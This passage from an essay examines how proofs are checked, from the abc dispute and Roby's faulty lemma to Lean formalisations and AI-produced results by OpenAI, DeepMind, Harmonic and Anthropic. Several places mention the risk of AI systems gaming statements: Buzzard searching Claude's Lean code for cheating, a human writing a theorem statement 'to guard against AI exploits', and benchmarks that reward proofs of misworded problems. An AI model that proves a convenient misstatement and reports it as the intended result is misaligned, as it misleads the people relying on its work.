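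The mathematician Kirti Joshi has since taken a third position. He holds that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix's criticism is wrong, and that his own theory fills the gap. Woit reports that both Mochizuki and Scholze disagree with Joshi.

Neither Deolalikar nor Mochizuki has accepted the criticism of his proof, but the criticism of Deolalikar's was easier for others to check. Immerman objected to a claim that Deolalikar had plainly made, in a branch of logic with established definitions. Scholze and Stix derived their result from a simplified version of Mochizuki's theory, and Mochizuki denies that the simplification is faithful. An outsider therefore has to decide what Mochizuki's papers mean before judging whether the disputed step is valid, and readers find the passage that should settle the meaning unclear.

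Thurston's readers also had to learn new terms, but he could point to people who had learned and were using them. Woit applies a similar test to IUT in *Zen University*, where he writes that the number of people who can convincingly explain the proof of Corollary 3.12 to others "has always been and remains zero". Mochizuki's supporters dispute this and say that more than 20 mathematicians understand the theory. Both statements could be true, but only an explanation that convinces outsiders would help to resolve the dispute.

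### What a proof in Lean would settle

A proof assistant seems ideal for this disagreement. In Lean, an author can keep two copies of a number system separate for as long as necessary, but has to define every map between them. A factor of N therefore cannot disappear because someone forgot which copy a number belonged to.

Mochizuki welcomes formalisation, but he says his main reason is to have a precise record of the theory that nobody can misinterpret, not to verify it. In April 2026 he described a five-stage plan, beginning with the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. His group had written "skeletal" code for the last part of that step but had not released it. The code starts from an intermediate statement he calls "Theorem 3.11.5", a name that does not appear in the original papers.

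Even if Lean accepts this code, this will show only that the corollary follows from Theorem 3.11.5 as the group has formalised it. Critics could then ask whether the papers prove that statement. Mochizuki himself says that the first stage, properly understood, shows that the second stage, the proof of Theorem 3.11, is the one of real interest.

Project LANA, a separate effort based at the ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan, aims to formalise the field surrounding IUT as well as to test IUT itself. It began preparing in 2023 and presented an interim report on 17 July 2026. Many of its members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) explains that the IUT papers do not make clear why two calculations of the same quantity should agree. The project has not decided whether this is a real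 gap or its members have failed to understand the argument, and it had no Lean proof of the step to report.

The LANA team set out to be neutral, stays in contact with Mochizuki and has been working on the theory for years. Its members stopped at the same point as Scholze, which is some evidence that the written argument is incomplete there. Their finding is not fully independent of his, because by then everyone knew where to look.

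Timothy Chow, a mathematician commenting on Woit's post, argues that a successful formalisation would be more informative than a failed one. A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would settle the main controversy at once. The formal statement needs little beyond whole numbers, primes and powers, so readers could easily check that it matches the conjecture. But if nobody produces such a proof, Mochizuki can blame the formalisers or Lean. No program can rule out that a sufficiently clever reader could build a proof from an idea in an informal text. Only a formal disproof of the conjecture would refute Mochizuki outright, and Chow doubts that anyone believes one exists.

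A Lean proof by another route would settle the abc conjecture but leave Mochizuki's papers unresolved. Mochizuki has been explaining his theory since 2012, whereas a formal proof depends little on its author's ability to explain it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis a day after its release, while Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

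### When the objection is wrong

Readers who reject a proof because its strategy looks impossible will sometimes reject a correct one. SIGACT News' *Complexity Theory Column 74* lists several false beliefs that most theoreticians once held. One was that NL and coNL, two classes of problems that need very little memory, are different. Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved that they are equal.

Another was that IP could not contain PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince a sceptical checker by answering its questions. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had given experts a reason to doubt the containment by finding an oracle relative to which it fails. Adi Shamir nevertheless proved that IP contains PSPACE by turning formulas into polynomials,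 a method that does not carry over to programs with oracles. The oracle result showed only that certain methods would fail, so a referee who treated it as a refutation would have rejected a correct proof.

An author's record can mislead readers too. Louis de Branges had already announced incorrect proofs when he claimed in 1984 to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture, a well-known problem about functions of a complex variable. Many experts were reluctant to read his long manuscript, but a seminar in Leningrad worked through the argument in detail and found it correct.

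## A wrong lemma under a sound theorem

Experts doubted de Branges's proof, which turned out to be right, but they can also trust a theorem whose published proof doesn't work. In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found such a proof while translating a 1965 French paper into Lean. Crystalline cohomology, a theory that number theorists have used since the 1970s, appeared to depend on that proof.

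Their work was a step towards formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project that Kevin Buzzard has led at Imperial College London since 2024. He did not expect it to uncover a serious error. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) wrote, "Everyone knows the proof is fine." He mainly wanted to test Lean, formalise some modern number theory in it and give people a version of the proof they could explore, though part of him also wanted to check the proof.

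### Divided powers

Integrating T gives T²/2, and integrating again gives T³/6. Number theorists often work in systems where such fractions make no sense. In arithmetic modulo 2, for example, 2 equals 0, so dividing by 2 is impossible. Divided powers are substitutes for Tⁿ/n! that obey the same rules without division. According to *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (de Frutos-Fernández, 2025), Henri Cartan introduced them in the 1950s, Norbert Roby proved the main theorems in the 1960s, and Pierre Berthelot then used them to develop crystalline cohomology. Crystalline cohomology is a way of studying equations in systems where these fractions make no sense, and Wiles and his collaborators used it in proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

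The notation x⁽ⁿ⁾ denotes the substitute for xⁿ/n!. One rule is x · x = 2x⁽²⁾, which matches x² = 2(x²/2). The product 2x⁽²⁾ is 0 modulo 2, but x⁽²⁾ need not be, so it can carry information that the fraction could not.

Proving that these rules never conflict is harder than writing down symbols that obey them, because there are usually several ways to calculate the same divided power. For example, taking the factor of 2 out of (2x)⁽²⁾ gives 4x⁽²⁾, while treating 2x as x + x gives 2x⁽²⁾ + x · x. The answers agree because x · x is 2x⁽²⁾. Roby had to prove that they agree for every expression built from the symbols.

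### The step that failed

The error is in the proof of Roby's Lemma 8. As Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, explain, he misquoted a theorem that he had proved correctly two years earlier. It concerns what happens to divided powers when we extend the coefficients from one number system, R, to another, S. In Lean's notation, where `S ⊗[R] X` means X with its coefficients extended from R to S, the two versions are:

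```lean
-- what Roby had proved in 1963
S ⊗[R] DividedPowerAlgebra R M  ≃ₐ[S]  DividedPowerAlgebra S (S ⊗[R] M)

-- what he quoted in 1965
S ⊗[R] DividedPowerAlgebra R M  ≃ₐ[S]  DividedPowerAlgebra S M
```

M is a collection of vectors, and `≃ₐ[S]` means the two sides have the same algebraic structure. The quoted version fails to extend M on the right.

This matters, for example, when R is the real numbers, S is the complex numbers, and M is the complex numbers treated as vectors with two real coordinates. Extending the coefficients of M from R to S gives vectors with two complex coordinates, whereas vectors in M itself have only one. Each algebra contains a copy of the vectors used to build it, so the quoted version would equate a two-dimensional space with a one-dimensional one.

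Lean would not accept the correct theorem as a proof of the false version, because the types differ. But the mismatch alone did not show that Roby had made a mistake, because Lean also rejects harmless shortcuts. Elsewhere he put an equals sign between two structures that are only isomorphic, meaning that a suitable map matches them up, and he never wrote the map down. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández had to supply many such maps, which mathematicians normally leave out to keep papers readable. On the page, the step in Lemma 8 looks like another harmless omission, so someone had to try to fill it in and realise that no map would work.

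### Why the experts weren't worried

Buzzard told the story on his blog, Xena, in December 2024. As far as he could tell, the written foundations of crystalline cohomology had a hole. He still expected the theory to survive, because mathematicians had used it so heavily for decades that a false foundation would probably have led to a visible contradiction.

This is the reverse of a global objection. It is a reason to think a correct proof must exist, without knowing where. It supports the theorem but doesn't show whether anyone has written such a proof down.

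Roby published another construction in 1968, and Berthelot and Arthur Ogus sketched a sound version of the 1965 argument in an appendix to their 1978 book. According to Buzzard, Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, pointed him to the appendix. When Buzzard later told Ogus that the appendix had saved the day, Ogus replied that it contained several errors, but that he thought he knew how to fix them.

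The repair keeps Roby's main idea. It starts with coefficients that allow division, such as fractions, where xⁿ/n! has only one possible value, so the rules cannot conflict. It then shows that these values stay inside a smaller algebra whose coefficients don't allow division. Every other case comes from an algebra of this smaller kind by setting some elements equal to zero, and the last step checks that the divided powers remain consistent.

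Lean showed only that Roby's written argument failed. The experts judged his theorem true, first from its long record of use and then from other informal proofs. By December 2025 Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández had formalised the repair in about 900 lines, but these still assumed one of Roby's other results as an axiom. The formal proof was therefore still incomplete more than a year after they had found the error.

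### Where the Fermat project stands

Buzzard's grant runs until September 2029. He aimed to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the 1980s, and never promised a complete formal proof. In April 2026 he could not see how anyone would formalise the whole proof by 2029, mainly because Lean lacked many of the definitions. He had asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, one of the objects in his proof. Its first attempt was wrong, the second less so, and the third nearly right.

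Five months later, Anthropic published a complete proof in 13 million lines of Lean, which Claude had written in 11 days. Anthropic says that people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of the Lean, the statement of the theorem. Claude built partly on code from Buzzard's project. Buzzard explains in *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, that Claude formalised a 1995 account of Wiles's argument and not the modern proof he is working on.

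Buzzard compiled the code and looked for signs of cheating. He had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and the roughly 100 lines it returned only set up a convenient command. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thinks the formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics, because he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem. But with the formalisation, Fermat's Last Theorem no longer depends on Lemma 8 or any other step that people have checked only on paper.

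For his own project, he still has to add basic number theory to Mathlib and produce a document in which people can explore the modern proof. The new code does little of this work. According to The Next Web, none of the code can currently enter Mathlib, because the library does not accept AI reviews and already has about 3,000 contributions waiting.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check one of his theorems. He and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding parts of analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits, so that they could use algebraic methods in it. According to the theorem, certain groups, which measure obstructions to doing this with what they call liquid vector spaces, are all zero. Much of their theory depends on this result.

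In his post on Xena, Scholze gave several reasons for wanting a formal proof. He had spent much of 2019 struggling with the argument and suspected that nobody else had checked the details, because study groups working through the theory had stopped before reaching that argument. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong, because some top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of another conjecture before a fatal mistake turned up. He thought that being 99.9% sure was not enough for a theorem that other people would use without reading its proof.

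The proof is delicate because it involves shapes that are not convex, so a line segment between two points in the shape can leave it. One example is the set of points (x, y) with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, (½, ½), because √½ + √½ is about 1.41. Averaging two points, a standard tool in analysis, can therefore lead outside the shape. Scholze and Clausen avoided the problem by replacing real numbers with series that have whole-number coefficients, much as a decimal expansion writes a number using digits and powers of 1/10. Scholze could check that this worked but did not understand why.

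Johan Commelin led the formalisation and wrote a detailed blueprint with Patrick Massot. Scholze answered the team's questions and filled in parts of the argument. The team began with the technical core, the part Scholze doubted, and Lean accepted it in late May 2021. Deducing the full theorem required much general algebra that Mathlib lacked, and Commelin and Adam Topaz led that work until the team finished on 14 July 2022. The team also wrote test theorems about its definitions so that readers could judge whether the formal statement matched what Scholze meant.

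Scholze reported in June 2021 that the team had found the original proof correct apart from small inaccuracies, though one of them had worried him. His argument measures the size of something by the smallest size among its many representatives, but there may be no smallest. For example, the positive numbers get as close to 0 as we like, but none of them is the smallest. The proof therefore had to allow a little slack at such points, and its estimates were tight enough that too much slack could have invalidated it. The repair was minor, but Scholze thought an informal check would probably have missed the problem.

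### Who did the understanding?

Scholze also said he had learned what made his proof work. The team had to formalise Gordan's lemma, a standard result about points with whole-number coordinates inside a cone. For example, every such point with 0 ≤ y ≤ 2x is a sum of copies of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The amount of convex geometry this required made Scholze realise that moving to whole-number coefficients turned a non-convex problem into a convex one.

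This is a clear counterexample to the claim that machine checking adds no understanding, if "machine checking" includes everything people do to prepare a proof for the machine. It is less clear how much Lean itself contributed. The kernel would have accepted the same proof even if Scholze had never noticed the role of convexity. He noticed it when he went back to a familiar lemma because other people needed it.

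Scholze concluded that Lean had also helped people to understand the proof. He said he had been unable to keep all of its objects in his head at once. Lean displays exactly what remains to be proved, and Commelin said he had often worked through the core of the argument seeing only a step or two ahead. While formalising the proof, Commelin also found a simpler replacement for an advanced construction in the original argument.

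People did not have to explain the Fermat proof to Lean, and Buzzard says he learned essentially no mathematics from the result. This suggests that Scholze's insight depended on people explaining his proof to Lean. The comparison is imperfect because number theorists had been studying Wiles's proof for thirty years and probably had less left to learn from it, while Scholze was puzzled by an argument he had only recently found.

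### What a proof is for

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), cited earlier for its account of the Standard View, the philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. By epistemic value they mean whatever allows a proof to do its job in mathematics, which includes more than justifying a belief. On their view, it is not surprising that a correct formal proof can teach an expert so little.

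They argue that it is not sufficient because a program could produce endless correct proofs of statements that nobody cares about. Even a proof of an interesting theorem contributes little if no one can use it to understand why the theorem is true. They see much of a proof's value in the work of producing it, such as finding good definitions and new methods, and the finished text may preserve little of that.

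They argue that formal correctness is not necessary, for several reasons. No single formal system can be the standard for all mathematics. Gerhard Gentzen's proof that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, for instance, uses an assumption that arithmetic cannot prove. Mathematicians also accept new results without waiting for anyone to formalise them. Incorrect proofs can also be extremely valuable. Henri Poincaré's papers of the 1890s and 1900s founded algebraic topology but contained many errors, including a false claim about which three-dimensional shapes are spheres. Correcting that claim led him to the Poincaré conjecture, and work on the conjecture and its generalisations helped earn several Fields Medals.

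Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that the Standard View has the relationship between formal systems and mathematical reasoning backwards. Logicians designed formal systems to describe reasoning that mathematicians already accepted. If a good argument does not fit a formal system, Weatherall and Wolfson think the system may be at fault, just as Newton's theory was at fault when Mercury did not follow the orbit it predicted.

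Roby's paper supports part of this, since his proof was wrong but contained the idea that later proofs used. But the argument from fruitful errors is weaker than it looks. Poincaré's false claim became fruitful after he found a counterexample to it. An unnoticed error does not lead to a better question, and people may go on building on it.

### Voevodsky's two mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky had this problem twice, and he described both cases in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*.

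Around 1990 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about describing shapes by purely algebraic means. In 1998 Carlos Simpson presented a counterexample to the theorem but did not find the mistake in the proof. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply, so until the autumn of 2013 Voevodsky believed that the mistake was probably Simpson's. Other mathematicians had doubts and avoided using the theorem, but none publicly challenged two such well-known mathematicians.

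The second mistake was in a paper from the early 1990s that became part of the foundations of motivic cohomology, the field in which Voevodsky won his Fields Medal. Several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 on and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky found the error himself when he lectured on the material in 1999–2000, with Pierre Deligne taking notes and checking every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and a corrected version appeared in 2006.

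This is the strongest reply to Weatherall and Wolfson. The seminar groups discussed the ideas, connected them with other work and used them to prove new things, which is what Weatherall and Wolfson say gives proofs their value. The groups may well have understood a great deal, but they still missed the false lemma. Voevodsky thought this happened because people rarely check a difficult technical argument in detail when they trust the author and the argument resembles ones they know to be correct. He was frightened enough to begin looking for a way to check his work by computer.

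Weatherall and Wolfson can fairly answer that people eventually found the mistake without a proof assistant. Deligne asked for every step of Voevodsky's proof to be explained, and checking Scholze's proof in Lean required much the same. But few authors have someone like Deligne in the audience, and Scholze turned to Lean because he could not rely on other readers.

They also accept that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments to be justified in believing a theorem, so the disagreement is largely about when correctness matters. They define correctness as what would survive indefinite scrutiny, and they know of no central, widely credited result whose error took more than a century of active research to find. Voevodsky had to decide which lemmas to use in his next paper, so he needed to know much sooner whether they were correct.

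## Checked proofs of doubtful statements

A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty proof of Voevodsky's lemma. It would have been no help if he had typed in a different lemma from the one he meant, because the kernel compares a proof only with the formal statement it receives. Small mistakes in a statement are easy to miss. Lean, with its library Mathlib, accepts all of these theorems:

```lean
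theorem anything (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n ∧ n < 3) : n = n + 1 := by
  omega

theorem squares_bounded : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ c : Nat, n * n ≤ c :=
  fun n => ⟨n * n, Nat.le_refl (n * n)⟩

theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The theorem `anything` states that n = n + 1 for every whole number n strictly between 2 and 3. The equation is false for every number, but no whole number lies between 2 and 3, so the theorem has no counterexample. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. A research theorem may have a dozen conditions spread over several definitions, and two of them can contradict each other without either looking odd.

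The intended claim of `squares_bounded` is that some number c is at least as large as every square, which is false. The formal statement puts "for every n" before "there is a c", so each n can have its own c, and the proof uses n · n. Swapping the two phrases gives the intended claim, which nobody could prove. The constant in the formal Kepler theorem also comes after a "for every", but there the weaker form is enough.

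The equation 1/x = 0 has no solution in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean x = 0 is a solution because Lean defines division by zero as zero. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, and 0 is a convenient choice. The convention leads to no contradiction, since rules such as (a/b) · b = a still require b ≠ 0. But anyone who formalises a problem with a fraction in it has to check whether a zero denominator adds an unwanted solution.

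Each of these theorems is true as written, so these are not soundness bugs, and additional kernels would accept the proofs too. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*, a report for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, mentions an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous theorems, statements with counterexamples and unreliable axioms. Findings can be trivial, so this is not an error rate, but all of that material had passed machine checking.

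### An easier version of Problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2023. In November 2025, Harmonic's theorem-proving system Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Problem 124 without human help.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers, the bases, each at least 3. Write down all the powers of each base, including 1. For the bases 3, 4 and 7 the list begins

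1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49,

with a separate 1 for each base. Is every sufficiently large number a sum of entries from the list, using each entry at most once? The bases d have to satisfy one condition, that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Here the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

The answer is yes, and the proof is short. Let M be the next entry on the list. For each base d, the powers already listed add up to (dᵏ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵏ is the next power of d. Since dᵏ is at least M, the total over all the bases is at least M − 1 times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1). That sum is at least 1, so the total is at least M − 1. Each new entry is therefore at most 1 more than the total of the earlier ones, which means the numbers produced by adding entries have no gaps. For example, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 4 produce every number up to 10, and adding 7 to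 those sums extends the range to 17. The proof is an application of a known result, Brown's criterion.

In 1996 Erdős and three co-authors asked a harder question, in which the list contains no 1s and the bases have no common factor. The list 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 cannot produce 5, 6, 8 or 15, and the question is whether every number beyond some point can be produced. Removing the three 1s lowers every total by 3, so the short argument no longer works. Aristotle's proof appears not to help with this version.

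Nguyễn (2025) opened the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* on the Lean community's chat site by asking whether the result was a big deal. Within an hour, Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew Erdős's problems should first confirm the formal statement. He added that the proof was very short, which he thought unlikely for an interesting problem. James Hanson objected that no theorem rules out short proofs of interesting results, but he too guessed that someone had written the statement down wrong.

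Their suspicion resembles a global objection, except that it concerns the statement rather than the proof. They had no reason to doubt that the proof was valid, so its ease suggested that the statement did not express the problem people had in mind. A kernel would not raise this suspicion, because it does not assess how hard a theorem should be to prove.

About two and a half hours after Buzzard's message, Bloom wrote that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős really had asked, in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder question and miswritten it. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Terence Tao said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, and Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle, believed that he had faithfully formalised a strengthening of the conjecture on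 the website. Both could be right. The easier wording came from Erdős himself, so comparing the Lean code with the website would not have revealed the problem.

### Keeping a list of open problems accurate

Buzzard had suspected an error in formal-conjectures, a public collection of open problems that Google DeepMind maintains in Lean. Statements of open problems are particularly prone to errors. When people formalise a known theorem, they also have to prove it, and they can't if the formal statement is false. A conjecture has no proof, so a misplaced bracket can go unnoticed until someone tries to solve the problem.

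An AI system that attempts the whole collection therefore also tests the statements in it. If it finds a three-line proof or an absurd counterexample, the maintainers can check the wording, correct it and leave the intended problem open. In the discussion of Problem 124, Joseph Myers proposed that developers report the misformalised statements their systems find, along with the successes and failures, and repeat the test as the collection grows. This method works best on errors that make a problem easy. If the misstated problem is about as hard as the intended one, people may accept a long proof of it without questioning the statement.

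Benchmarks have the same difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, a model has to prove either a conjecture or its negation in Lean, so it can earn the same credit whether a wording error makes the statement true or false. An update to a library can also change the definitions that a statement uses. *Lean Eval*, another benchmark, requires its problem statements to compile with two versions of Lean and its libraries, but does not check that they mean the same in both.

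People can also write the statement to be proved themselves, to keep an AI system from choosing a convenient one. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that when Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise a proof for Problem 367, he wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits".

### Fifty correct answers to the wrong questions

This trouble has other sources besides formalisation. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia wrote informal proofs, and a language model inside the agent discarded most of them, leaving 212 for people to examine. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the examiners set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

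| What the examiners found | Responses (of 200) |
|---|---|
| The argument was fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| The argument was correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| The argument was correct and answered the intended question | 13 |

If Aletheia had written Lean proofs of the statements as it interpreted them, the kernel would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments and saved experts a great deal of time. It would have accepted the other 63, but 50 of those (79%) would still have answered the wrong question. Useful answers would have made up about 21% of the accepted proofs, compared with 6.5% of the original 200.

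That calculation slightly understates Lean's usefulness. Some of the 50 answers went wrong because the website or Erdős had left something out, but the most common cause was ambiguous terminology. Aletheia had not received the website's conventions, so it confused, for example, two operations that mathematicians both call convolution. Lean defines these separately, so whoever writes the statement has to choose one. A specialist who made that choice in advance would have prevented such mistakes, but an AI system that formalised the problem itself could have repeated them.

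Problem 75 was harder to diagnose. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem, and the website had accurately copied the problem's wording from one of Erdős's papers. Feng and colleagues learned that the paper's wording was flawed only after they consulted outside experts, and even a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved the error.

Checking the proofs was easier than finding out whether someone had already solved the problems. Eight of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature, and experts judged that none of the remaining five would justify a research paper on its own. At one point, nine solutions had seemed new. Lean cannot detect whether a problem has already been solved. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later produced a checked solution to Problem 397, but according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problem had already appeared in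 China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The unit-distance disproof

By the spring of 2026, AI systems were settling problems that experts had tried hard to solve. The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. With four points, a square with sides of length 1 gives four such pairs, and a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles with the same side length gives five. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that for large n this maximum is n¹⁺ᵉ, where e shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

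On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The model used algebraic number theory to build arrangements of n points with at least n¹⁺ᵟ pairs at distance 1, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, doubling the number of points multiplies this lower bound by about 2.02.

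The same day, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, which gives a shorter, simplified and somewhat generalised version of the proof that they had checked, and traces its main ideas to earlier work in number theory. They reached a clear verdict quickly, but they had a head start. OpenAI had solicited their comments, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports, and two mathematicians at the company had already verified the proof, according to Computational Complexity.

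Mathematicians have continued to rework the argument. In August, the blog post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* explored ways to prove the result with as little number theory as possible. The Lean versions came afterwards, so people had read the proof before Lean checked it.

### The ten results of August

On 1 August, OpenAI released ten more results, produced by an internal version of its next major model, Astra, and this time every result had a Lean certificate. OpenAI put the statements in separate files so that people could check them. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore skip the proofs, which make up more than 99.7% of the material.

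The rest is dense. The twelve statement files introduce 218 definitions of their own, and the files differ widely.

| Subject of the statement file | Local definitions |
|---|---|
| Codes on high-dimensional spheres | 60 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 |
| Non-sofic groups | 3 |

The closest vector problem asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point, and the result is that even approximate answers are hard to compute. "Hard" has a technical meaning, so the file defines its own Turing machines, which are idealised computers, and its own version of the class NP. If either definition is wrong, the theorem could be true but not be about hardness in the standard sense.

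Kallel and El Louadi criticise OpenAI for defining notions locally instead of using Mathlib's versions, which many people have examined. The criticism is fair where Mathlib has a suitable definition, but often it has none. Buzzard complained in the Problem 124 discussion that Mathlib could not be used to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another famous open problem, because it defined neither of the two quantities that the conjecture says are equal.

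According to Kallel and El Louadi, OpenAI's metadata labels the Lean files "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI agent reviewed them. OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, gives neither the label nor any file sizes. According to the announcement, people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalised the arguments. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness but does not name anyone who compared the formal statements with the original problems. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that the label shows only how OpenAI recorded the review and does not prove that no person read the files.

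Kallel and El Louadi contrast the May proof, which people read, with proofs that only machines had reviewed. They count five mathematicians on the May paper, but it has nine authors. A larger weakness is that the statements being proved are not comparable. The unit-distance theorem can be stated formally with little more than points, distances and counting, so its meaning was never likely to cause a dispute. The August result that Kallel and El Louadi concentrate on takes far more to state, and its meaning did cause a dispute.

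### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be combined. Moving the hand of a four-hour clock gives one group with four elements, and flipping two light switches gives another. The groups differ because repeating any flip undoes it, but a one-hour move must be made four times to return the hand to its start.

Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, called its group von Neumann algebra, which may not preserve all of the group's structure. For example, addition on a four-hour clock and flipping two on/off switches give different groups but the same algebra, which consists of lists of four complex numbers multiplied entry by entry.

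In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen to countable groups that have both infinite conjugacy classes (ICC) and Kazhdan's property (T). A group is ICC if every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates gxg⁻¹. Property (T) means, roughly, that whenever the group acts on a space by rotations and nearly fixes some direction, it also fixes some direction exactly. The clock and the switches do not refute the conjecture, because a finite group cannot be ICC.

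In *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) explains how OpenAI's counterexample uses the same difference between two steps and four. Each group in its basic pair combines a commutative part with a second group, H, that acts on it. In one commutative part, repeating any element twice returns to the start, while in the other some elements need four repetitions. No element of H except the identity ever returns to the start, so the difference remains and the two combined groups are not the same. Their algebras still match, because an algebra of this kind depends on how H moves the points of a certain space associated with the commutative part, but not on how those points add together.

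J. L. Nielsen published a critique the day after OpenAI's announcement. According to 梦晨, Nielsen traced 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups was not ICC and did not have property (T). He suggested that the code might define property (T) incorrectly, apply a proof about part of a group to the whole group, or use a different group from the one in the manuscript. He also argued that the lemmas about ICC concerned a transformed version of the group. He presented his two objections in Lean too, with no `sorry`.

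If the formal statement is right, two of the suggested faults cannot invalidate the formal counterexample to the conjecture. Kallel and El Louadi report that the statement explicitly requires both groups to be ICC and defines ICC in the standard way. If so, the kernel has checked that the groups constructed in the code are ICC. It would also have rejected a proof that applied a lemma about part of a group to the whole group. If the manuscript describes different groups, it needs correcting, but the groups in the code would still be a counterexample.

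The kernel checks whether each lemma applies to the groups actually used. Kallel and El Louadi nevertheless class the dispute as one that a reader cannot settle from the statement alone, because it concerns whether certain lemmas apply to those groups. Everything about the formal claim that a specialist still has to judge, including the definitions of property (T) and the algebras, is in the 223-line statement file.

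Nielsen's Lean code doesn't change this. If Lean is sound, Nielsen's theorems and OpenAI's can both be true only if they concern different objects or definitions. To refute the certificate, someone would have to prove in Lean that the group in OpenAI's theorem is not ICC under OpenAI's definition. The two theorems would then contradict each other, which would expose a bug in Lean and not just in one proof.

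OpenAI's definition of property (T) may not be equivalent to the standard one. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes. Kallel and El Louadi observe that OpenAI's definition tests only actions on spaces in the same universe as the group, while the standard definition has no such limit. They leave it to an expert to decide whether this matters.

For a countable group, restricting the definition to spaces in Lean's lowest universe doesn't exclude any violations of property (T). Suppose the group acts on some huge space so that it nearly fixes a vector v but fixes no nonzero vector exactly. Applying every element of the group to v gives only countably many vectors. The smallest closed subspace containing them also gives a violation, and it has a copy in the lowest universe. This argument takes a few lines, but the reader has to know both how property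 (T) works and what a universe is in Lean.

Few people approached the dispute that way. By 28 August, according to Kallel and El Louadi, a mathematician at OpenAI had rebutted the critique and commentators had found an apparent error in its group theory. Others had noticed that Nielsen's institution seemed to exist only as a website and that his text looked machine-written. Some participants asked language models which side was right. Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that a specialist had read the statement and explained what it meant.

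On 13 September theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, shared the critique's abstract, which claims that the conjecture remains open.

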